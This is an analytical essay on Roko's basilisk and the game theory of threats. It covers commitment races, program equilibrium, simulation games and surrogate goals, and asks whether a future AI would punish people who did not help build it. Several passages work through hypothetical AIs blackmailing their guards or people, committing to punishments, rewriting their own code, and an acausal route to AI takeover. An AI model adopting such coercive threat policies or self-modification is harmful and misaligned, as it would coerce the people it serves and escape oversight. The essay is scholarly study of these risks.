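Rewarding helpers can also take fewer resources than punishing refusers. In the earlier case, 10% of people would help anyway, the AI's policy raises that to 12%, and each person's help is worth 100 units to the AI. If punishing a refuser and rewarding a helper each took resources worth 1 unit, punishing would take an average of 0.88 units per person and rewarding would take 0.12, even though the AI would also reward people who would have helped for nothing. The extra help is worth an average of 2 units per person in both cases, so the AI would gain 1.12 by punishing and 1.88 by rewarding. When one reward takes as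 much as one punishment, rewarding takes less in total whenever fewer than half of people help. A benevolent AI has a further reason to prefer rewards, because the happiness of the people it rewards is good by its own standards.

Once the AI exists, though, it already has whatever help it will get from the past. Its position resembles the hitchhiker's in another of Parfit's puzzles, which Yudkowsky and Soares also discuss. The hitchhiker is dying in the desert. A driver will take him to the city only if he agrees to give her $1,000 from a cash machine when they arrive. She can't make him pay, but she detects lies with 99% accuracy. Being left in the desert would be as bad for him as losing $1,000,000.

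Once he is in the city, followers of CDT and EDT see nothing to gain by paying. The driver can tell this in advance and usually leaves them behind. Under FDT he pays:

- a policy of paying loses 0.99 × $1,000 + 0.01 × $1,000,000 = $10,990 on average
- a policy of not paying loses 0.99 × $1,000,000 = $990,000 on average

Like Gauthier's farmer, the hitchhiker returns a benefit he has already received, and an AI that followed FDT could reward its helpers for the same reason. But the driver can read the hitchhiker's face, and people today have no similar way to tell what a future AI will do. If they would be equally hopeful whether or not the AI was going to reward them, it loses no help by giving them nothing. It might still reward them because it cares about them or thinks it fair, but not as a way to get their help.

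A promise of rewards also weakens the case for adding punishments. People who would help for a reward don't need a threat, so the AI has fewer people left to persuade with one. If the threat makes some people who would have helped for a reward distrust or oppose the AI, it also loses their help.

### People who cannot prove that they would refuse

The AIs in these examples have source code that somebody can inspect, but a person can't offer that kind of proof. She may sincerely say that she would never give in to a threat and then give in when she is frightened, as victims of ordinary blackmail often do. Schwarz distinguished deciding to do something from binding oneself to do it. Someone who has bound herself will carry out the plan automatically, without reconsidering it. He was inclined to think that an ideally rational agent would be able to bind itself in this way, but most people can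 do so only to a limited degree.

People therefore can't count on refusing every threat, but they can remove the AI's reason to punish without refusing every time. Suppose that 10% of people help anyway, and that the others help only if they expect punishment and give in. Of those others, 30% expect punishment if the AI really is a punisher, and 25% expect it if the AI is harmless. If each person's help is worth 100 to the AI and it loses 1 for each person it punishes, it gains from punishing only if more than about 19% of the people who expect punishment give in. If people are worse at telling the two kinds of AI apart, and 29% expect punishment from a harmless one, that threshold rises to about 77%.

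Refusing threats protects people less if the AI gains far more from one person's help than it loses by carrying out a punishment. An AI that could not tell individuals apart might then gain by threatening everyone, even if very few gave in. Refusal alone would remove its incentive only if almost everyone refused.

But a person's inability to prove that she would refuse doesn't show that she would comply. Even if she does give in, the AI has a reason to punish only if its actual policy caused her to. If she never helps, the AI will eventually have better evidence of her refusal than any promise could have given it.

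## 2010 to 2026: What if both sides try to commit first?

Fiona's refusal does not protect her from a blackmailer who threatens people regardless of how they would respond. A blackmailer could therefore try to commit to punishing every refusal, whatever his targets have resolved to do.

One reader of Armstrong's post about the boxed AI asked whether a rational guard would then keep a commitment to reset the AI. An AI that had already committed to threaten everyone would threaten this guard too and carry out the threat when he refused, so both would lose. The reader concluded that whoever makes a commitment known first has the advantage, so anyone who might ever want to blackmail someone should publicly commit right away to ignoring other people's commitments to refuse.

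The payoffs from the three-outcome game show the problem. The threatener's payoff comes first in each cell.

| | She gives in to threats | She has bound herself to refuse |
|---|---|---|
| He has bound himself to punish refusals | 5, −2 | −1, −10 |
| He has not bound himself | 0, 0 | 0, 0 |

If he sees that she has committed, he leaves her alone. If she sees that he has committed, she complies. If both commit without seeing the other's commitment, he punishes her, and both get their worst result.

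Both can have good reason to take that risk. He gains by binding himself if the chance that she will comply is above 1/6. Suppose he would also bind himself whenever he saw that she was still open to threats. Staying open then leaves her with −2. Committing to refuse is worth −10*t* to her, where *t* is the chance that he binds himself without checking whether she is open to threats. This is better than −2 if *t* is below 1/5. If he thinks there is an even chance that she will comply, and she thinks there is a 10% chance that he has bound himself without checking, both have reason to commit.

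Under the same post, someone offered to make the threatener's commitment, promising to decide whether to blackmail people without considering how each would respond. Another reader objected that the two commitments differ, because blackmailing people who never pay does not get a blackmailer what he wants. The table supports this objection. Among people who look before they act, someone committed to refusing always gets 0, while someone committed to punishing loses 1 every time he meets a refuser, so he needs enough other targets to give in to make up for those losses.

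### Why would the target look?

A commitment to punish is useless if the target never finds out about it. Wei Dai asked why a person or an AI would make the effort to verify an opponent's commitment when they would be better off if the opponent could not commit. For example, a guard could refuse to read the boxed AI's proof that it will carry out its threat.

Someone answered that the AI might also have committed to punish anyone who refused to inspect its code. Dai agreed that he would inspect the code if he believed that, but asked how he would have come to believe it instead of the opposite. He would have to learn about this second commitment somehow, and he would have no more reason to look into it than into the original threat.

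People verify commitments that benefit them. Suppose a child asks for a new video game and promises not to play it during exams, and the family agrees to lock the console in a safe with a timer. The parent inspects the safe carefully because she wants to be able to trust the promise. The target of a threat has no wish to verify it, so the threatener has to rely on her learning of the commitment by accident or being unable to stop herself from working it out.

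### The race to commit

In *The Commitment Races problem* (2019), the AI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo described the problem in general terms, for agents that choose only by expected consequences and ignore how a situation came about, even if someone created it maliciously. He called such agents both bullies and cowards, because they threaten anyone they expect to give in without retaliating, and they give in to any credible threat themselves unless they have enough of a reputation to protect. Among such agents, whoever commits first can largely control what the others do.

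His simplest example is the game of chicken, in which two drivers speed towards each other and each hopes the other will swerve. These illustrative payoffs are for one driver, and the other's are the same with the roles reversed.

| | He swerves | He drives on |
|---|---|---|
| She swerves | −0.5 | −1 |
| She drives on | 0 | −10 |

If she throws her steering wheel out of the window and he sees it, he will swerve, because swerving gives him −1 and crashing gives him −10. She then gets 0. But he may have already thrown out his own wheel without her noticing. Let *r* be the chance of that, and suppose that if both drivers keep their wheels, both swerve.

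- Throwing out her wheel is worth −10*r*.
- Keeping it is worth −*r* − 0.5(1 − *r*), or −0.5 − 0.5*r*.

She does better by throwing out her wheel if *r* is below 1/19, or about 5%. If each driver thinks there is a 3% chance that the other has already thrown theirs out, both throw out their wheels and crash. If both had kept their wheels, each would have lost only 0.5.

Thinking for longer can make an agent worse off here, although it usually leads to better decisions. While she is thinking, she may learn that he has committed, or work out that he is going to, and then her best response is to swerve. If she had committed before she found out, he would have had to swerve instead. Each agent therefore wants to commit while it still knows little, even though all of them would do better if everyone learned more first. Kokotajlo worried that even an AI wiser than its builders might make its most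 important commitments early on, before thinking them through.

A commitment to resist bullying can also go wrong. In another of Kokotajlo's examples, two AIs think briefly about game theory and then alter themselves to punish bullies heavily, but they define bullying slightly differently. One uses the Nash bargaining solution, which picks the deal with the highest product of the two sides' gains. The other uses the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution, which gives each side the same fraction of the most it could have gained.

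Suppose two AIs can choose among three deals. The first deal is worth 10 to the first AI and 0 to the second, the next is worth 0 and 10, and the last is worth 8 and 6. They can also use a weighted coin to choose between deals. The Nash solution is the 8 and 6 deal, since 8 × 6 is the highest product available. The Kalai–Smorodinsky solution gives each AI about 6.7 on average, by choosing the 8 and 6 deal five times out of six and the 0 and 10 deal otherwise. If the first AI insists on 8 and the second insists on 6.7, each considers the other a bully and they go to war, even though the second AI would give up less than 1 by accepting the Nash solution.

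One objection is that people seldom make or carry out devastating threats, so AIs might not either. Kokotajlo replied that people are bad at binding themselves, whereas an AI might only have to change its code. As a toddler, a friend of his used to threaten to hold her breath until her parents gave her candy, and it was lucky she could not truly commit to it. He was not certain that commitment races would be a serious problem, but he had once resolved to be updateless from then on, and he was glad he could not make the resolution binding.

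In the discussion of Kokotajlo's post, a reader suggested making commitments conditional, for example by promising to retaliate unless some new fact emerged. Kokotajlo answered that an agent would still have to think of the right exceptions. While doing so, it might realise that some kind of opponent would threaten it regardless, and be tempted to make an exception for that opponent too.

Another reader suggested a driver could wear a blindfold, which would leave the other driver with no reason to throw out the wheel. She could also carry a laser scanner that beeped if the other car swerved, to help her avoid some crashes. Kokotajlo thought a blindfold was itself a kind of commitment, because its wearer commits to acting on what she already believes. Two blindfolded drivers can still crash if each expects the other to swerve.

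### Agreeing slightly less than five times in six

Yudkowsky doubted that two very intelligent agents would have to race to commit first. He had invented timeless decision theory because he suspected that such agents could do better than mutual defection in the prisoner's dilemma, and he recommended suspecting that they could also do better than racing.

In Yudkowsky's example, he and another person can share $10 if they agree on how to divide it. Otherwise, they both get nothing. Yudkowsky thinks $5 each is fair, but the other person demands $6 and claims to be committed to it. Yudkowsky accepts with a probability slightly below 5/6, so the demand earns the other person slightly less on average than the $5 they would have got by asking for a fair share. The same rule works for larger demands. The probabilities in the table are rounded down so that each of these demands earns less than $5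 on average.

| Demand | Chance that he agrees | Demander's average | His average |
|---|---|---|---|
| $5 | 100% | $5.00 | $5.00 |
| $6 | 83% | $4.98 | $3.32 |
| $7 | 71% | $4.97 | $2.13 |
| $9 | 55% | $4.95 | $0.55 |

Committing earlier does not help the demander, because the chance of agreement depends only on the size of the demand. Yudkowsky gets less on average than if he always accepted $4, but he gives nobody a reason to ask for more than $5. His rule also loses fewer deals than refusing every unfair demand. If the demander sincerely believes that $6 is fair, the two sides still reach a deal 83% of the time, whereas the two AIs with different bargaining solutions never would.

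This works well when both sides have similar ideas of fairness. If two people in the same position have $10 to share, an equal split is an obvious choice. Many bargains have no such obvious split. The further apart the two sides' ideas of fairness are, the more often they end up with nothing. One side could adjust its idea of fairness after repeated refusals, but then a stubborn opponent could gain by refusing until it did.

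The rule also relies on the demander caring how people respond to demands. A critic described a demander who turns the rule around by finding out what split you consider fair and punishing you according to how far it is from his own. If you responded to incentives as the rule requires him to, you would adopt his idea of fairness. Yudkowsky answered that he did not expect intelligent agents to compete over who could be more sophisticated, and that he would refuse if someone tried to get $9 this way. The critic pointed out that Yudkowsky would then lose the remaining $1.

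Yudkowsky thinks agents who get stuck in commitment races are behaving like idiots. But an agent may punish people for no benefit because it made a commitment that seemed useful at the time. Wei Dai wrote that he had thought about the problem on and off since 2009 without much progress, and that he didn't know how to turn Yudkowsky's example into a general decision theory. Yudkowsky agreed that he had described what a solution should look like but didn't have one.

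A version of the rule applies to threats. The threatener has no fair share to claim, so his target only has to keep his average payoff at or below the 0 he would get without threatening her. In the three-outcome game, she can give in with a probability of up to 1/6, the point at which he breaks even. If her help is worth 100 to him, she can give in only about one time in a hundred. The more her help is worth to him, the closer she must come to refusing every threat.

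### Committing with an open mind

Some researchers have looked for ways to commit early without being stuck with an early mistake. In 2023, the Center on Long-Term Risk, a research group that studies conflict involving AI, published *Open-minded updatelessness* by Macé, Clifton and Kollin. The paper considers agents that have not thought of a possibility at all, as opposed to agents that have thought of it and judged it unlikely.

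Their main example is a game of chicken between a driver and a perfect predictor. The predictor forecasts how she would respond if it swerved and if it drove on, then makes the move that is better for it before she acts. She gets 0 if the predictor swerves and she drives on, −1 if the predictor drives on and she swerves, and −10 if they crash. If her policy is always to drive on, an ordinary predictor foresees this and swerves.

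There may also be a "crazy" predictor that drives on whatever she is going to do. Let *p* be the probability that she has met one:

- A policy of always driving on is worth −10*p*.
- A policy of swerving if the predictor drives on is worth −1, because an ordinary predictor will foresee it and drive on too.

She should therefore plan to swerve if *p* is above 1/10.

Now suppose she had not considered that a predictor might be crazy when she adopted the policy of always driving on. She sees the predictor drive on, which she had thought impossible, and realises that crazy predictors might exist. If she is closed-minded, she keeps to her policy and crashes. If she is open-minded, she asks what probability she should have given to crazy predictors at the start, and switches to the policy that would have looked best with that probability. If she settles on one half, always driving on would have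 been worth −5, so she swerves.

An ordinary predictor can exploit this. If it foresees that driving on will make her think of crazy predictors and swerve, it drives on, and she gets −1 instead of 0. Macé and colleagues considered a stricter version, in which she keeps her original policy whenever changing it would leave her open to exploitation. Under that version, she crashes if the predictor really is crazy. They showed that no version can always both choose the best policy according to the revised probabilities and avoid exploitation, and they preferred to accept some exploitation.

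The AI researcher Abram Demski begins *In Defense of Open-Minded UDT* (2024) with a different problem for agents that stick to their original probabilities. A perfect predictor called Omega tosses a coin, which lands tails, and asks the agent for money. If the coin had landed heads, Omega would have given the agent a larger sum, provided it predicted that the agent would pay on tails. An updateless agent pays because this policy looked profitable before the toss. A week later, Omega asks for money again because of the same toss. The agent pays again because its original probabilities still treat heads and tails as equally likely. An AI that ignored what people had done would be in much the same position each time it punished someone.

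Other critics doubt that updatelessness would settle bargaining between superintelligences even if they all adopted it. An updateless agent's commitments depend on the beliefs it started with. One that started out expecting everyone else to adapt to it might be stubborn, and it might avoid revising that belief for fear of losing its advantage. Yudkowsky disagrees that updatelessness means being afraid to learn. He thinks information should never harm a rational agent unless someone deliberately punishes the agent for having it.

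Some proposals would reduce the damage without deciding who should give way. Under one, commitments would become binding only after a waiting period, and each party could withdraw at the end of it depending on what the others had done. Its author accepted that this could start new races. In April 2026, the Center on Long-Term Risk published a research agenda on safe Pareto improvements, which are changes that leave every party at least as well off however the bargaining turns out. For example, the two drivers might agree that if both refuse to swerve, each will pay a fine of 2 instead of crashing. Such arrangements are easiest between parties who can deal with each other directly, and a person cannot do that with an AI that does not exist yet.

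### Who is first if the AI does not exist yet?

Kokotajlo noted that "first" does not refer to clock time. Each agent learns about the others as it thinks, and yields to the commitments it knows about when it chooses, so the outcome depends on whose policy the other party takes into account. The person always acts before the AI, but that does not guarantee that she wins the race.

In the game with the predictor, the driver acts second but is still first in this sense, because the predictor swerves in response to her policy. Roko's AI would have to be in the driver's position, and the person would have to be the predictor.

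To remain the first to commit, the AI must also ignore the person's refusal when it chooses a policy. That would be hard for an AI that learned about the world from human records, because by the time it worked out any decision theory, it might well already know how people had behaved.

An updateless agent judges its policies by what it believed when it became updateless. If the AI already knew by then who had helped create it, it would expect no extra help from a policy of punishing the others. For the policy to seem useful, the AI would need to have become updateless before it knew about the people it was supposed to influence, or to have started with a decision theory that ignored what it knew about them.

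The person can decide whether to help without trying to model the AI, and most people do so without having chosen this approach. One reader who discussed the blindfold pointed out that in acausal cases either party can cut off communication by not simulating the other. Kokotajlo replied that this cuts it off in only one direction, because the other party can still see you. That is an advantage for someone facing a threat, because the AI can see that she is not responding to its policy, so even a commitment to punish her regardless would not get it any help.

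A race could still lead an AI to punish people by mistake. Suppose a young AI guesses that half of its targets would foresee a punishment and comply. With the payoffs from the three-outcome game, committing to punish seems to be worth 2 per person. Later, it discovers that only one person in a hundred complied, so the commitment is worth −0.94 per person. If it is closed-minded, it punishes the other 99 anyway.

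An open-minded AI might stop punishing people if it had never considered that they might be unable to tell a punisher from a harmless AI. Once it thought of this, it would revise its starting beliefs and could drop the policy. But if it had considered this and wrongly thought it unlikely, it would keep punishing people, because an open-minded agent revises its starting beliefs only for possibilities it had failed to think of.

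Wei Dai has described a threat that resembles Roko's. People who exploit others today usually have to guard against rebellion and keep their victims alive to work. Dai suggested that an exploiter could use acausal threats to avoid these problems, by demanding that its victims build an AI with the exploiter's goals and let it take over. Kokotajlo was more optimistic about how AIs would treat each other. He pointed out that most people would probably pay a ransom for someone they love, but kidnapping is still rare because governments suppress it.

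Kokotajlo agreed that an AI which deferred to people about threats would handle them roughly as well as those people do. Dai thinks people handle threats badly and many give in to empty ones. An AI that had learned this habit from people could be a much better target than they are, because it might be able to work out what the threatener would really do.

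## 2004 to 2026: Threats between programs that can read or simulate each other

Roko's argument applies best when the target can read the AI's program, as Alice can read Bob's. Since 1984, economists and computer scientists have studied players like these and proved theorems about what two parties can achieve when each can check the other's policy instead of guessing it.

*Program Equilibrium* (Tennenholtz, 2004) gave the field its central definition. Each player submits a computer program instead of choosing an action. Each program takes the text of the others as input and outputs its player's move. A program equilibrium is a set of programs, one for each player, such that no player could do better by submitting a different one.

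In the prisoner's dilemma, both players can submit this program:

```
if the other program is identical to this one:
    cooperate
else:
    defect
```

If both players submit this program, the texts match and both cooperate. With the payoffs used earlier, each gets $10. If one player submits a different program, the other's program defects and the player who switched gets at most $1, so neither gains by switching. Even followers of causal decision theory (CDT) can cooperate this way in a game they play only once, because the text each player submits causally affects what the other's program does.

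### What the folk theorem allows

Tennenholtz defined a player's threat point as the most she can get when everyone else tries to keep her payoff low. In the prisoner's dilemma it is $1, which a player can always get by defecting. He proved that a program equilibrium can produce any payoffs that the players could reach by each choosing a strategy, random or not, as long as everyone gets at least their threat point. It cannot produce any others. Game theorists call a result of this kind a folk theorem.

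Many of these equilibria are unfair. In an interview with Filan (2026), *Caspar Oesterheld on Program Equilibrium*, the computer scientist Caspar Oesterheld described one in which one player always cooperates and the other cooperates only 60% of the time. With the same payoffs, the first player averages $6 and the second $12. The first accepts this because the second's program defects if the first submits any other program, which would leave the first with at most $1.

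The theorem also allows threats. Suppose the players in the three-outcome game choose at the same time, so the threatener can punish the target even if she complies. The threatener's payoff comes first in each cell.

| | He leaves her alone | He punishes her |
|---|---|---|
| She complies | 5, −2 | 4, −12 |
| She refuses | 0, 0 | −1, −10 |

If neither can read the other's program, she refuses and he leaves her alone, because each does better that way whatever the other does. His threat point is 0 and hers is −10. The outcome in which she complies gives them 5 and −2, so some program equilibrium produces it. For example, both can submit a text with these instructions:

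- If the other program is identical to this one, the target complies and the threatener leaves her alone.
- If it is different, the target refuses and the threatener punishes her.

If either submits a different program, she gets at most −10 or he gets at most 0, depending on who switches. Neither wants to change, so she complies and he never has to punish her.

But refusal is also an equilibrium, in which she submits a program that always refuses and he submits one that always leaves her alone. *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (2026) shows more generally that if neither player would change their action in the original game, programs that always take those actions are also in equilibrium. Readable code makes the threat possible, but the theorem does not imply that the players will end up in that equilibrium. She has no reason to submit the text that makes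 her comply unless she expects him to submit the same text.

The theorem even allows punishment that serves no purpose. Suppose she complies 20% of the time and he punishes her 90% of the time, whatever she does. He averages 0.1 and she averages −9.4, both above their threat points. He keeps punishing her because if he submitted a different text, her program would always refuse and he would get 0. Neither player could do better by changing programs alone, though it is hard to see how they would arrive at this arrangement.

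### Programs that simulate each other

If two programs cooperate only when their texts match exactly, adding a single space to one makes both defect. Programs can check for less exact signs that an opponent will cooperate, but those are easy to fake. Oesterheld recalled an early tournament in which many programs searched their opponents' code for particular words. He thought that the winner had contained such words and defected anyway.

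Another approach is for a program to cooperate if it finds a proof that its opponent will cooperate, and defect otherwise. Löb's theorem, a result in logic, implies that two such programs will both find the proof and cooperate, rather than wait for each other forever. If each instead looked for a proof that the other would defect, and defected on finding it, both would defect. The question of whether Roko's AI would punish may have self-confirming answers of the same kind.

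Proofs about a large neural network may be impossible to find, so Oesterheld looked for a method that needs only the ability to run the other program. The obvious method is to simulate the opponent and copy its move, but if both programs do this, each simulation starts another and neither program ever produces a move.

Oesterheld (2018), in *Robust program equilibrium*, solved this by adding a small probability, written ε, of stopping:

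- With probability ε, cooperate without looking at the opponent.
- Otherwise, simulate the opponent playing against this program, and do what it does.

Two such programs still simulate each other, but at every level there is a chance ε that the program stops and cooperates. The chain of simulations therefore ends with probability 1. The last program cooperates, the one above copies that, and so on up to the two real players. If ε is 1%, the chain contains about 99 simulations on average. With a smaller ε, the programs take longer to run but cooperate less often with an opponent who always defects. At 1%, they cooperate with such an opponent one time in a hundred, so the defector averages $1.14, far less than the $10 it would get by cooperating.

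The program responds to what its opponent does, not to how the opponent's code is written, so differences in spacing no longer matter. Oesterheld compared it to tit for tat, the strategy for repeated games that begins by cooperating and then copies the opponent's last move. He also showed how to turn other strategies that depend only on the opponent's last move into programs of this kind.

A threatener can use the same design. Suppose his program leaves the target alone with probability 1%, and otherwise simulates her and punishes her if she refuses. If she always refuses, she averages −9.9, so she does better by complying. If she always complies, he gets 5 and cannot improve on that. This is an equilibrium, and her program can be written differently from his without breaking it. But the threat still works only if she gives in. If she submits a program that always refuses, his program gets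 him −0.99, and he would do better by leaving her alone.

Simulating several players raises two further problems. Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2024), in *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria*, point out that if each program simulates two others with probability 1 − ε, every simulation starts nearly two more on average, and the process may never end. If a program instead simulates one player at random, it may be unable to tell whom to punish, because a player who defects may only be responding to a third player's defection. Cooper and colleagues solved both problems by giving all the programs the same sequence of random numbers, which each program uses to determine how many levels of simulation remain. They also proved that without this shared sequence, programs that work by simulation cannot reach every outcome in Tennenholtz's theorem.

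### When looking has a price

In these models, both players can read each other's programs without giving up any payoff. *Game Theory with Simulation of Other Players* (Kovařík, Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2023) studies games in which only one player can simulate the other, and must give up some payoff to do so.

In their main example, Alice has $100,000 and is considering letting an AI from a company called Bobble manage it. If the AI is honest, she and Bobble each make $25,000. If it cheats, she loses her savings and Bobble takes $150,000. Without simulation, she expects it to cheat and keeps her money. Suppose she can pay $7,000 to run the AI in a sandbox and see what it will do. She would like to skip the test and trust it, but if she always did, Bobble would always cheat. In the new equilibrium, Bobble cheats 7% of the time, and Alice tests the AI five times in six and otherwise trusts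 it without testing it. On average, she gains $16,250 and Bobble gains $25,000.

Kovařík and colleagues proved that cheap simulation allows both players to gain in a broad class of games where the only obstacle is that one player cannot trust the other. In zero-sum games, where one player's gain is the other's loss, simulation can benefit only the simulator. In other games it can hurt the player who has it, even if it is free and she doesn't have to use it. Their example has these payoffs, with the simulator's first:

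| | Left | Right |
|---|---|---|
| Up | 0, 3 | 1, 2 |
| Down | 2, 1 | 0, 0 |

If she cannot simulate him, he chooses left, which is better for him whichever row she chooses. She chooses down, so she gets 2 and he gets 1. If he expects her to simulate him, he can choose right, knowing that she will see this and choose up. He then gets 2 and she gets 1. She would be better off if everyone knew that she could not simulate him.

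Simulation can also hurt both players. Suppose two people could each make 100 from a joint business, but the first could then simulate the second's choice of password and steal his share. The second person would foresee this and turn the project down, so neither would get anything.

The target of a threat can be in the same position as the simulator who would rather be unable to look. Suppose the target in the three-outcome game can pay 0.8 to find out whether the threatener has bound himself to punish refusals. There is an equilibrium in which she never pays and always refuses, and he never binds himself. Looking would tell her only what she already expects. But there is another in which she looks one time in six and otherwise refuses without looking, while he binds himself 10% of the time:

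- If she refuses without looking, she averages 0.1 × −10 = −1.
- If she looks, she pays 0.8 and complies only if he has bound himself, so she averages −0.8 − 0.1 × 2 = −1.
- If he binds himself, he averages 5 × 1/6 − 1 × 5/6 = 0, which is what he gets by not doing so.

In this second equilibrium, the target loses 1 on average, and the threatener gains nothing and punishes her about one time in twelve. If she could not check whether he had committed to punishing her, committing would never get him more than staying free. This supports Wei Dai's suspicion that a target has little reason to verify a commitment to harm her.

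In Roko's scenario, the AI might simulate people. Kovařík and colleagues assume that a simulator who has learned the other player's move always makes the best reply to it, and so never carries out a threat when doing so would leave it worse off. They acknowledge that this assumption limits how widely their results apply. Under it, an AI that simulates a person learns whether she helps and then leaves her alone either way. Anyone who thinks the AI would still punish her has to reject the assumption, and so cannot use these results to show that simulation makes the threat effective.

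A simulation may also reveal less than the other player's exact move. *Game Theory with Simulation in the Presence of Unpredictable Randomisation* (Kovařík, Hammond and colleagues, 2024) considers a simulator who learns only the probability of each move. In its trust game, Alice and Bob each make $20,000 if Bob's robot is honest. If it cheats, she loses $100,000 and he gains $100,000. Simulating the robot costs Alice $2,000. If the robot were always honest, Bob could lower its honesty to 99%, since Alice would still trust it after seeing the odds. He could continue down to about 83%, where trusting the robot is barely worthwhile for Alice even though she has already paid for the simulation. But then she no longer earns back the $2,000, so she stops simulating, and they are again playing the game without simulation.

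They proved that learning the odds fails in this way whenever the simulated player sees the simulator's move before acting. An AI deciding how to treat its helpers would already have seen who helped. So if people could work out only the probability that it would reward them, and not whether it actually would, that knowledge alone would not secure a deal that benefited both sides.

It can help if Alice has an option between trusting Bob fully and walking away. Suppose that with partial trust, each makes $10,000 if the robot is honest, and she loses only $25,000 if it cheats. Once the robot's honesty falls below about 88%, she prefers partial trust, which is worse for Bob than full trust, so he has a reason not to make the robot any less honest than that.

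### Making a failed threat less harmful

None of these results prevents two programs from misjudging each other, so that one refuses and the other carries out its threat. Some researchers have therefore tried to make that outcome less terrible. Oesterheld suggested one method in unpublished work in 2016, and Tobias Baumann, who works on reducing future suffering, named and developed it. Baumann's *Using surrogate goals to deflect threats*, which the Center on Long-Term Risk posted in 2018, proposes giving an agent an extra goal that doesn't matter to anyone, so that others will threaten that goal instead of something valuable.

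In his example, Alice fears that Bob will threaten to kill her unless she gives him money. She changes her goals so that she also cares intensely about preventing the existence of a platinum sphere exactly 42.82 cm across. Bob can now threaten to make the sphere. She may still pay him, because the sphere would horrify her, but if she refuses and he carries out his threat, nobody dies.

Baumann wanted threats against the new goal to be about as attractive to the threatener as threats against the old one. If they are less attractive, the threatener may punish Alice for the change by targeting what she originally cared about. If they are more attractive, she will receive more threats. Bob also has to believe that she has changed, but once she has, she would rather keep the change secret so that nobody threatens to make a sphere. Baumann therefore thought it would be easier for her to announce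 the change before making it.

*Safe Pareto Improvements for Delegated Game Playing* (Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2021) generalizes the idea to people who delegate a game to representatives, such as AI agents. The people can agree to restrict the representatives' options or change their goals. This is a safe Pareto improvement if it is certain to leave none of the people worse off than the original game would have.

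Suppose the threatener and the target in the three-outcome game both delegate to AI agents. The owners agree that the threatener's agent will threaten only to make a platinum sphere, which uses the same resources as the original punishment, and that the target's agent will treat the sphere as being as bad as that punishment. The agents now face a game with the same structure as before. If they play it the same way, the owners get these payoffs, with the threatener's first:

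| What the agents do | Original threat | Threat to make the sphere |
|---|---|---|
| The target's agent complies | 5, −2 | 5, −2 |
| It refuses and the other agent lets it go | 0, 0 | 0, 0 |
| It refuses and the other agent carries out the threat | −1, −10 | −1, 0 |

The target's owner gains 10 in the last row and loses nothing in the others, and the threatener's owner is no better or worse off in any row. The two owners can agree to this without knowing how likely each row is. If the chances were 60%, 30% and 10%, the target's owner would lose 1.2 on average instead of 2.2.

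The result depends on assuming that agents play two games with the same structure in the same way. Sauerberg and Oesterheld (2025), in *Promises Made, Promises Kept*, list this among the usual assumptions behind such proofs. They studied improvements based on promises that people can check by watching the game, such as a promise not to use certain actions. *Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games* (2024) uses readable programs instead. If two programs would otherwise reach an outcome that is bad for both, they switch to one that is at least as good for each. *Implementing surrogate goals for safer bargaining in LLM-based agents* (2026) tries to build the idea into language-model agents by making them respond to the substitute threat exactly as they would to the real one.

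A person would find it much harder to adopt a surrogate goal, because she cannot decide to dread a platinum sphere. If she could, Roko's AI might make a sphere instead of tormenting her. But a benevolent AI would consider making a sphere much less bad than making her suffer, so it would have more reason to adopt a policy of threatening people.

### A person and an AI that nobody has built

The theorems about programs that read each other assume that the code is readable, that the players know what game they are playing, and that each program can respond to the other. Two AI agents working for different companies might satisfy all these conditions, but a person alive today and a future AI do not.

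Oesterheld said he might have a vague model of how another person's brain works, but there is no source code he can run. An AI might one day reconstruct a person well enough to simulate her. But Roko's threat requires her to read the AI, whose program does not exist yet. Even if somebody published a design today, she would have to trust the builders to use it. Kovařík, Oesterheld and Conitzer list this as a problem even between parties who exist at the same time, since one could hand over fake code or change the real code afterwards. Oesterheld's closest human parallel to readable code is an institution with public laws and declared policies, such as a government that refuses to negotiate with terrorists, but an AI that nobody has built has no laws or record to consult.

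Tennenholtz's program for the folk theorem spells out in full the agreed outcome and each player's punishment. Whoever writes it therefore has to know who the players are, what they can do and what each outcome is worth to them. In Roko's scenario, a person's help may affect which AI gets built, so she is partly choosing her opponent. She does not know what it will want from her or how much of its resources a punishment would use. A program written for one AI might respond wrongly to another, and she would find it equally hard to arrange a safe Pareto improvement with a party whose losses she can't identify.

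The last condition matters most for the AI's incentive. In the threat equilibrium, the threatener keeps the punishing program because the target's program would refuse if he submitted a different one. Someone who decided in 2010 whether to help cannot respond this way to a program written in 2050. In Tennenholtz's terms, she has submitted a program that always makes the same move. Punishing her gains the AI nothing unless she understood the AI well enough in 2010 that a different program would have led her to decide differently.

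## 2015 to 2026: Which decision rule and goals would such an AI have?

Even if someone in 2010 had been able to predict a future AI, the AI would have reason to punish her only if its decision theory took her prediction into account. An AI that follows causal decision theory (CDT) would ignore her prediction. But a capable AI could rewrite itself, and agents that follow CDT sometimes have good reason to stop following it.

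### What a CDT agent would turn itself into

Soares and Fallenstein used a four-step prisoner's dilemma to work out how such an agent would change. At time 1, an agent that follows CDT can rewrite itself. At time 2, someone copies it. At time 3, the agent and its copy can each rewrite themselves, and at time 4 they play against each other. With the payoffs used earlier, each gets $10 if both cooperate and $1 if both defect.

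At time 1 there is only one agent, and its copy will inherit whatever program the agent adopts. Rewriting itself to cooperate with the copy will therefore cause both to cooperate, so the agent makes the change and gets $10. If it misses this chance, it has the same goal at time 3 but treats the copy's program as fixed, because it can no longer change it. Rewriting itself to cooperate could now only lose it money, so it stays as it is. The copy reasons the same way, and each gets $1.

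An agent at time 1 can foresee this and has reason to prevent it. Soares and Fallenstein conclude that it would rewrite itself to act, from then on, in whatever way would have had the best effects if chosen at the moment of the rewrite. It would then do well in every Newcomb-like problem that began after the rewrite but still do badly in those that began earlier. Retro blackmail exploits this weakness by using a copy of the agent's code from before the rewrite.

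Roko's scenario begins before the AI does. Suppose that events happen in this order:

- **2026:** A woman reads Roko's argument, guesses how a future AI would treat her, and decides not to help.
- **2045:** Engineers switch on an AI that follows CDT.
- **2046:** The AI rewrites itself to do better against predictors.
- **2047:** It finds a record of what the woman did.
- **2050:** Another AI reads its new program and decides whether to make a deal with it.

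In 2046 the AI can still affect what the other AI will read in 2050, so it has reason to bind itself to keep its side of a deal. But it would gain nothing by committing to punish the woman, because it cannot affect what she guessed in 2026. It therefore makes no such commitment and leaves her alone in 2047. It would do the same if it had rewritten itself in its first second, because she would already have made her guess 19 years earlier.

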